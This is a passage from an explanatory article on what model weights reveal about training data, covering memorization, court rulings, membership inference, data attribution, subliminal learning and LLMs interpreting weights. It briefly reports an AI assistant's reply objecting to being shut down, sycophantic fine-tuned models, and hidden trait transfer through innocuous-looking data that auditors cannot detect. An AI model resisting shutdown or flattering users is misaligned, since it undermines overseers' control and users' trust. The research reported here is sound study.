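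The most detailed evidence comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They took 100-token passages starting about every ten characters through each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the other 50. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1 percent. This standard is demanding, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 80 percent would produce all 50 only about once in 70,000 attempts, well below the threshold.

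By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But the memorized passages covered about 96.3 percent of the first Harry Potter book, compared with less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Starting from a few opening words, the model also generated a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

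Developers trained all three models in the next table on Books3. The percentages show how much of each book lies in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts on average.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Most of the models had memorized almost nothing of most of the books, so being in the training data is clearly not enough for a book to be memorized. Larger models generally memorize more, and popular books tend to be memorized the most, probably in part because the web contains many copies and quotations of them.

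Failing to recover a text from the weights is not evidence that it was absent from the training data. Meta trained on Books3, but someone who had only the weights and this test would have found almost no trace of *Sandman Slim*. The amount recovered also depends on the test. Cooper and colleagues could recover about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they gave it 50 tokens of the book at a time, and nearly 80 percent when they gave it 800.

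Even a successful recovery doesn't identify the document that a text came from. The researchers ran the same test on Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. From one book in Books3, it had memorized only a few famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably learned these from other sources. Likewise, an auditor who recovered a memorized sentence about a postcode would know that the model had seen the sentence, but not whether it came from the bank's files or a newspaper.

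### How much a match proves

A good language model can often predict the next few words of a text it was not trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The study compared Wikipedia passages from the training data with similar passages written after the data was collected. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent and about 0.04 percent, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorization.

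The same kind of comparison can detect memorization that would never show up in a model's outputs. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors, which the model could not have seen. They counted a passage as memorized if the model assigned it a higher probability than any passage of the later book's own prose. By this more sensitive standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But someone making 100,000 attempts at each passage would probably extract only 12.3 percent of the book word for word.

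Some of the remaining passages are extremely improbable. If a passage has a probability of 10^−21, a person making 1,000 attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Someone with the weights can calculate that probability in one forward pass, which is an advantage over only reading the model's outputs, but they must already have the passage. Weights are therefore much better for checking a suspected text than for finding an unknown one.

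Weak tests can greatly overstate how much of its training data a model has memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that commercial models, after further training, could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, whereas researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could have assembled some of the matching phrases from the prompt. The paper's measure gave 19.4 percent for one book even in a comparison that the paper described as "near-zero extraction". Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which ran to hundreds of words, are genuine, and thinks it plausible that further training can reveal a great deal of hidden memorization.

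### Court rulings on whether weights contain works

Courts have had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. GEMA complained that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics by nine German authors largely word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that both memorizing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in its outputs infringed copyright. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores works as probability values in its parameters rather than as plain copies.

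OpenAI could not rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) explains that the court applied that exception to preparing training data but not to training the model. The ruling was not final, and Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI announced an appeal. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the court mistook an incidental effect of training for copying and stretched the legal meaning of "reproduction" too far.

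GEMA also won a case in Munich against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that the court ordered Suno to pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found the model copies the songs because people can get the originals back out of it. The court compared this to JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some of the original. According to the same article, the ruling directly contradicts the London High Court's 2025 ruling on Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the company behind an image generator.

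The comparison with a JPEG suits a song that a model can reproduce, but it is misleading for the training data as a whole. A JPEG loses a little detail throughout a picture, whereas Llama 3.1 70B kept nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another. This difference did not matter in the Munich cases, which concerned particular works (the lyrics in the first and six sample compositions in the second). Neither ruling implies that an auditor could recover whichever training records mattered to a decision.

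### How much the weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much data a model can store in total. They trained small language models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so any information a model contains about a sequence must come from memorizing it.

Each sequence had 64 tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, because 2^11 is 2,048, so a whole sequence takes 704 bits. A trained model can shorten this description if it gives the sequence a high probability:

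bits still needed = −log2(probability the model gives the sequence)

If a sequence takes 704 bits to specify without the model, and the model gives it a probability of 2^−100, then 100 bits are enough to specify it with the model, so the model has stored the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the whole dataset and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorization.

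Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for another family of models trained on random labels. The 3.6 figure is therefore good enough for a rough calculation, but it is not a universal constant.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could store about 29 billion bits. That is about one bit, or the answer to one yes-or-no question, for every 520 training tokens. The weights must also store everything else the model has learned, such as grammar. A model of this size cannot contain a readable copy of most of its training data. If it contains long passages word for word, it must have lost nearly all the detail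 of much of the rest.

At the same rate, the loan model's eleven weights could store about 40 bits. That would be just enough for the outcomes of 40 past cases at one bit each, leaving no room for anyone's income, debt or postcode.

Fine-tuning data is more likely to fit in a model's weights than pretraining data is, because companies often fine-tune large models on fairly small datasets. Suppose the bank adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to an open-weight language model and trains only those weights on its loan files. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that such adapters could store at least 2 bits per parameter on one model. An adapter with 10 million parameters could then hold about 2.5 megabytes, roughly the size of 10,000 loan records of 250 characters each. The paper measured this capacity with random data, and ordinary fine-tuning may memorize much less.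 But a bank that published its adapter could not assume that its customers' records were too large to fit in it.

Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on enough real text, with all duplicates removed, reproduced training passages hardly more often than unseen ones. They attribute the remaining matches to good prediction and argue that generating a text does not necessarily prove that a model memorized it, which seems to conflict with the evidence from books. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen passages may have had near-copies in the training data, and that a comparison with suitable unseen text can still provide valid evidence of memorization. Both groups agree that a match is weak evidence without such a comparison. These findings and the evidence from books conflict less than the conclusions suggest, because commercial training data contains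 many repeated passages, while Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from theirs.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Suppose our applicant wants to know whether the bank trained its model on an application she made five years ago. Membership inference can help answer this without getting the model to reproduce the application. It estimates whether an example was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model's loss on that example is unusually low.

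An example can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict. The strongest tests account for this by training many comparison models, some with the example and some without it, and checking which group the model being investigated resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 comparison models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to find out how well this works for language models.

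One test of whether a model was trained on a given example is scored by the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With typical training, in which the model sees each example once, the test always scored below 0.7. It scored 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made examples easier to detect. For one model, the score rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

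A test for whether an example was in the training data can be better than guessing and still be unreliable for an individual. Hayes and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples that their test rated most likely to have been in the training data, and 713 of them had been. For many other examples, the result was close to chance and could change with the order of the training data. An applicant should therefore be wary of a confident answer about whether her own record was included.

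None of those 713 examples was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of producing the continuation word for word. Weights can therefore contain some evidence that an example was in the training data even when extracting it is impractical.

For a large commercial model, hardly anyone could afford to train over a hundred comparison models, so investigators usually have to use cheaper tests. Some of these scored well in earlier studies, at about 0.8, but in better-controlled comparisons the cheaper tests often barely beat guessing. The earlier studies had compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it, so a test could score well by picking up differences between old and new text.

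Morris and colleagues predict that a simple test based on loss will fail for the average example once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Their formula was fairly accurate when they checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Because the formula describes the average example, the test might still detect someone whose record appeared many times.

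A negative result is even harder to use. The test may have missed a faint trace of an example, or training on it may have left no detectable trace, since the effects of examples used early in training tend to fade.

### Finding data with the same effect

An auditor may not need the exact training records if other data can show what kind of training a model received. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding such data. It requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which are available for many open-weight models because developers often publish a base model along with a fine-tuned version.

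The method compares the change in the weights with the change that each candidate document would have caused. Suppose the bank trains the loan model further on new records, which lowers the weight from income to h1 by 0.2 and raises the postcode weight by 0.3. Someone who has both versions can try out our applicant's form. With a bad outcome, one training step on her form would lower the income weight by about 0.05 and raise the postcode weight by about 0.03. Multiplying the matching changes and adding the products gives a score:

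(−0.05) × (−0.2) + 0.03 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02

The same form with a good outcome would push both weights the other way and score about −0.04, so the version with a bad outcome fits the change better. But forms from many other people with flagged postcodes and bad outcomes, including customers of a different bank, would fit it too.

For language models, Morris and colleagues started with a pool of Wikipedia passages. In their main tests of text classification, the fine-tuned model labelled each passage with one of the categories it had learned. The researchers then calculated each passage's effect on the network's last layer, both at the original weights and at points between the original and fine-tuned weights. They selected 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000, choosing each one so that their combined effect pointed towards the fine-tuned weights. They then trained the base model on these passages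 to see how well it learned the original task.

One task was to sort articles from the AG News collection into four categories. A model trained on randomly selected Wikipedia passages got 65.62 percent right. Training on the passages that the method selected raised accuracy to 80.05 percent, compared with 88.32 percent for the real training data. Training on the passages with the highest individual scores gave 47.97 percent, probably because many of them were similar to one another.

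The change in the weights clearly contained useful information about the task. But the fine-tuned model had labeled even the random passages, so part of the 80 percent came from its answers rather than from the change in its weights. The method was less successful on two other tasks. It raised accuracy from 40.15 to 59.91 percent when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, compared with 88.01 percent for the real data, and from 55.21 to 63.79 percent when judging film reviews, compared with 80.87 percent for the real data.

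These results do not mean that the method recovered the training data. It found Wikipedia passages that could have a similar effect in training to the original news articles. Morris and colleagues measured how far the selected passages were from the real ones in meaning, using a distance that is smaller for more similar collections. On AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for the selected ones and 0.685 for real training examples. The method therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap in distance, compared with nearly two-thirds of the gap in accuracy.

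Thudi and colleagues found that different datasets can lead to nearly the same weights, so other data can substitute for the original training data, which is hard to identify. The results also depend on the pool of text searched. When Morris and colleagues searched film reviews for material to teach the news task, accuracy was 36.3 percent, compared with 81.8 percent when they searched other AG News articles.

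Another experiment added the real training examples to the pool. As the share of real examples rose, the selected data became more similar to the original training data and more useful for training. This suggests that an investigator who already has a leaked or suspected dataset might be able to identify parts of it as training data.

If the bank had fine-tuned a language model on its loan files, an auditor could use the method to look for public documents that would change the weights in the same direction. Many documents about defaults in the flagged postcodes might suggest what the model had learned, but they could fit the change in the weights whether the bank's files recorded missed payments or loan officers' refusals. The weights preserve a few training texts almost completely but contain only faint or undetectable traces of most others, so the records behind a disputed decision may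 not be among those preserved.

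## Would the training data explain the decision?

If the bank hands over its past loan records as well as the weights, an auditor could find out whether the postcode's weight of 1.2 came from missed payments or from loan officers' refusals. But the applicant may want to know which specific records, if any, caused the model to reject her application.

A model with a single weight illustrates what the training records add beyond the weights. It predicts the same number for everyone, and training minimizes the average squared error by setting that number to the mean of the labels. Five past cases labelled 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 give a weight of 0.6. Without one of the 0s the weight would be 0.75, and without one of the 1s it would be 0.5, so anyone with the labels can calculate how much each case mattered. Nobody can work this out from the weight alone, because other labels could have produced it.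 Four 0s and six 1s also give 0.6, but removing a 0 from those ten cases would raise the weight only to 0.67.

### Estimating the effect of one record

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to an output. The direct way is to retrain the model without each record in turn, but a bank with a million records would need a million training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from one trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. If a model trained on n records, removing one of them has roughly this effect:

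change in loss on the disputed case ≈ (1/n) × g(case) · H⁻¹ · g(record)

Here g(record) is the gradient of the loss on the training record, which measures how strongly that record pushes on each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all n records curves as the weights change, and so how much the records together resist a push. Multiplying g(record) by the inverse of H converts the push into a change in the weights. Multiplying by g(case), the gradient of the loss on the disputed case, converts that into a change in the loss on that case.

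If the loss for the one-weight model is half the squared error, each gradient is the weight minus the label, and H is 1. For a new case with a correct label of 1, removing one of the 0s should change the loss by about (1/5) × (−0.4) × 0.6 = −0.048. Retraining gives −0.049. The same method is less accurate for the weight, predicting 0.72 when retraining gives 0.75, but this error shrinks as the dataset grows.

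Someone who has only the weights can calculate g(case) but not the other two terms, because g(record) requires the record and H is an average over all the records. The records alone aren't enough either, because all three terms depend on the trained weights.

The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, but neural networks usually break both assumptions. The formula is also hard to compute for large models, because H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10^18 entries for a model with a billion weights.

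In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated H for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the top texts included a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. But they acknowledged that influence functions are a poor match for the actual effect of retraining a neural network, and they could search only a fraction of the training text.

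### Working backwards through the training run

The best current methods use the whole history of training instead of only the final weights. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) starts from one prediction and goes back through every training step to calculate how the prediction would have changed if each training example had counted slightly more or less. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1 percent of the training data, retrained the model, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On a 2-billion-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned, it scored 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than chance.

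Explaining one prediction this accurately takes three to five times as much computation as the training run, and a second prediction takes the same again. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation for large numbers of predictions by combining several in each backward pass and estimating the result for each. They have tested this on language models of only 92 million parameters.

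MAGIC also needs the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings, because it has to repeat the training run exactly. An auditor with only the final weights and the loan records could not use it.

MAGIC can also fail on long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied it to a model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch. The numbers in the calculation grew by about 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps this compounds to a factor of more than 10^50, and 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but they then predicted the effects of retraining little better than chance, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. On a somewhat larger model, over stretches of only 100 steps, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

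Training settings also affect how reliable these methods are. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a common mistake in them, which is to assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. On a language model with a billion parameters, the corrected method reached a correlation of 0.67 when each training step was very small, but only 0.28 when the steps were twelve times larger. An auditor might therefore get a reliable answer about a short round of fine-tuning on the bank's files, but not about the months of pretraining before it.

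Even an accurate list of influential records applies only to one training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated (at most 0.09). The kinds of data that mattered most stayed the same, however. The models were learning multi-step arithmetic, and when the researchers removed the worked examples from one stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems. When they removed the same amount of randomly chosen data instead, it solved 148. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, an auditor may learn more by asking what the model would have done if all of one loan officer's decisions had been left out of training than by looking for a single record to blame.

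### Finding the same words in the data

Another approach, which takes much less computation, is to search the training data for the words the model produced. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest passages of a response that occur word for word in the data, keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and shows up to ten documents that contain each one. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds.

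OLMoTrace doesn't use the weights. It would show the same documents if a person had written the response, so a match can't show that a document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The tool found the same calculation in the training data, but the model may have either remembered it or worked it out. If a bank's model wrote "we are unable to offer you credit", the search would probably find many letters with the same wording, but they might have nothing to do with the decision.

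OLMoTrace can also fail to rank the true source first. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code is often enough to cause this, because each new name interrupts the match.

Influence scores might do better, since they use the weights. The tests of MAGIC checked whether its scores predict what retrained models do, not whether the top-ranked texts look relevant to a human reader. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested relevance with three methods that are based on Koh and Liang's formula and need less computation than MAGIC. They searched the training data for sentences with a certain property, then trained one model with the sentences they found and one without. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring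 sentences for each question had the property.

The results varied widely. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top sentences had the property. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best figure was 30 percent, while a standard word-matching formula got 100 percent. For facts, such as a country's capital, the influence methods reached at most 35 percent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connected (for example, Paris but not France), and only 19 percent mentioned both.

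Those one-sided sentences may well have been real causes. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then retrained it without any sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of those facts, and without many that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost only 261 of the facts. The search may have missed some phrasings, but models can also learn or guess a fact from indirect evidence. Removing sentences also corrected some mistakes. For example, without the sentences about Warsaw, a model could stop preferring Warsaw to Prague as the Czech capital. Someone searching the data for the source of that mistake would be unlikely to start with sentences about Poland.

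### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes nobody could recognize the cause by reading the data. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

In the basic experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

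van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 answers per student and extended it to politicians and to lists of chess moves. In the most striking case they describe, the student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers and the control student in about 0.06 percent. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. But the effect was uneven. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, and one of the three models they tested, Ministral 8B, hardly changed at all.

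This can happen in the loan model. Suppose someone makes the bank's model harsher by changing h2's weight in the score from −1 to −1.2. This model, the teacher, then scores thousands of applicants, none of them from a flagged postcode. The student begins as a copy of the original model, and training adjusts only the weights that lead into the score. To match the teacher on applicants with large debts, training has to move h2's weight to −1.2 in the student too. That weight also carries the effect of the postcode, so our applicant's score falls from −0.65 to −0.90. An auditor who read every training record would find no flagged postcode. If the student had separate units for debt and postcode, training would have copied only the harsher treatment of debt.

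Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher's outputs on any data moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that transfer might require shared ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models that differed in known ways. They counted the runs in which the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and measured how much it increased in those runs.

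| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without them.

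Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is a fragile result of training a small adapter instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 percent without a prompt. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so the effect is real and doesn't require an adapter, though its strength is hard to predict.

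The data can still contain the cause. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, made-up lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect. The signal was largely in these frequencies, which a reader would never notice and could not interpret without knowing how a particular model responds to them. In such a case, the weights can be more informative than the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the trait a student acquired by comparing its weights with the original model's, without using any of the training data.

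### Chance in training

The one-weight model ends up at 0.6 whatever number it starts from. A neural network's final weights usually depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its data. Two networks trained with different seeds can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about one person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If one seed gives an applicant a score of 0.05 and another gives −0.05, the same records lead to an approval and a refusal. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that nobody can attribute such a difference to the data. MAGIC avoids this problem by holding the seed fixed, so it explains how the records affected this run but not why a run with another seed would have ended differently.

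*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) measured the effect on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The study trained sets of 101 models, each with its own seed and its own random resample of the data. For roughly 20 percent of the classifications, the models disagreed so much that the result of picking one was close to a coin flip. That figure reflects the resampling as well as the seeds, and the models were not neural networks. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that there may be many equally good models whose predictions mostly agree, so the problem may be far smaller than worst-case calculations suggest.

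A bank can add random noise during training to prevent a model from revealing individual customers' records, but *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) shows that stronger protection of this kind makes more decisions depend on chance. Chance also makes advice to applicants less reliable. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) notes that people whose predictions vary between models are more likely to be affected when a company updates its model, so the new model may still refuse an applicant who raised her income as advised.

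Such differences don't always affect the final decision, because a loan officer may overrule the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research had rarely tested whether these differences affect what people decide.

An auditor with the records and the training program can at least measure how much chance mattered by retraining the model with a hundred different random seeds. If nearly all the new models refuse our applicant, the records and the bank's design choices are enough to explain her refusal. If half of them approve her, the records explain why her case was close, but her refusal depended on the random seed.

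## Can a language model read another network's weights and say what it does?

Retraining a model a hundred times requires the bank's records and its training program. A much easier option for an applicant who has only the weights is to paste them into a chat with a language model and ask what the network does. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that this sometimes works. The work directly tests the argument that weights allow only recalculation, because the language model answers from the printed numbers without running the network.

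Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small networks, each trained to play a simple video game on a grid. They asked which game each network played and told Astra not to run code or use a calculator. Astra named all four games (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) without a list to choose from. It gave its Breakout answer, for a network with 17,253 weights, 99 percent confidence.

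The Breakout answer is easy to follow. According to *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), the weights for the player's position lie along the bottom row of the grid, so the player must be a paddle, which points to Breakout. This is like noticing the 1.2 next to "postcode" in the loan model, but with thousands of numbers to look through.

Astra also identified which shape each of three image generators draws. Using code, it found exactly which attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) copy earlier text in each of three small language models. This answers part of the mechanism question.

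A harder test used two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. One was honest and the other was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with the user. From the weights alone, Astra did not pick the sycophantic version in any of four attempts. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts Astra had written, it chose correctly for all three pairs it saw. Maier points out that guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Attention patterns are activations, so this success also depended on running the models.

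### What the critics objected to

*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) mainly criticizes the announcement for mixing two techniques. Astra worked from raw numbers without code in only three experiments: the games, the shapes, and the repair of a network that drives a simulated car. Those networks had between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. In the most striking experiment, Astra edited a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. To do this, Astra wrote Python programs and ran the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, much as a human engineer would.

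Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that the games were easy to identify. Each input to the network stood for one cell of the grid and had a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". Three lines of Python turn the first layer of weights into a picture, and Goedecke thinks most people could recognize at least three of the games this way. The task also doesn't require one of the strongest models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, used a model running on a laptop to identify three of the games correctly, in 46 to 65 minutes each.

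These objections make the feat less impressive, but they don't show that the answers came from anywhere other than the weights. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) cites a replication by the Alan Turing Institute in which shuffling the weights within each layer's matrix reduced the answers to chance. A model guessing from the prompt or the size of the network would have done equally well after the shuffle, so the order of the weights mattered. Goedecke's point limits how far the result extends, because few hidden units or inputs in a large language model have labels.

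Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write game-playing networks from scratch. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes one with 20,486 weights that scored 517 at Breakout, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training. Maier explains that Astra designed a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then converted the program into weights. The free-software comparison between weights and compiled code fits this case well. But writing weights for a known program is a different skill from finding an unknown program in trained weights.

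### Where Claude read and where it guessed

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment. Kundu also included ten untrained networks to see whether Claude would invent a purpose for them, and Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained.

The game-playing networks in this study were harder to picture because their inputs, the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, have no layout on a screen. All four networks also had the same shape. Claude named the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts and identified three of the four games. Atari enthusiasts and researchers know what many of the bytes stand for, and published lists of these meanings mattered. As with the grid, the weights were informative largely because Claude could find out what the inputs meant.

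Claude also picked the sycophantic Gemma in six of six attempts from the weights alone, where Astra had failed. Claude could analyse the weights with code and had the model's vocabulary. The six attempts covered three pairs of models, so guessing would get all six right one time in 64 if the attempts were independent, or one time in eight if both attempts on a pair always agreed. Kundu does not rank Claude and Astra, because the fine-tuned networks and other details differed. The result is encouraging, but identifying which of two models tends to flatter people doesn't explain why that model agreed with a particular user.

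Claude did much worse when Kundu asked about training data. One small language model had been trained on Python code, one on Japanese written in Roman letters, and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. In the same runs, its list of copying heads always included the one Kundu had measured, so it could find part of a network's mechanism even when it was guessing at the training data.

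Claude's other answers about training data followed a similar pattern. In 47 of 56 runs where Kundu showed it networks for simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, Claude named the standard benchmark that matched the number of inputs and outputs. In 11 of 21 runs with networks trained to draw circles, squares or triangles, it said the networks had learned from handwritten digits.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports the same problem with image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a popular collection of small photographs in ten categories, and any network with 32 by 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like a CIFAR-10 network from its shape alone. Claude gave that answer for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but also for networks trained on pictures of fast food. It described an accurate classifier of satellite images as one for photographs of animals.

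If our applicant asked a language model where the bank's network came from, it would probably answer that the network had learned from records of repayments, because credit models usually do. It might well give the same answer if the network had learned from loan officers' refusals instead, so the answer would not be evidence of where the network came from, even though it would sound like evidence.

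Kundu's repair of the Qwen model also shows that a successful repair doesn't prove that the repairer found the cause of the fault, since very different edits fixed the same one. Astra had removed one internal pattern from two layers, which reduced the model's tendency to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Claude left that pattern alone and changed the output instead, by making the choice of words more random and changing the scores for "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. This raised the mathematics score from 6.7 percent to between 51.4 and 58.1 percent, depending on how often Claude could run the model. The extra randomness alone accounted for about a third of the improvement.

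### Reading the weights or testing the network

Liu and Yang designed their study to separate reading weights from calculating with them. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. Each patient had ten clinical details and ten invented laboratory values between 0 and 10. These laboratory values had no medical meaning, so Astra could not use medical knowledge to guess their effects.

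In some of the data, Liu and Yang planted a relationship for the network to learn. One was a threshold:

extra risk = 0.9 × max(third laboratory value − 6, 0)

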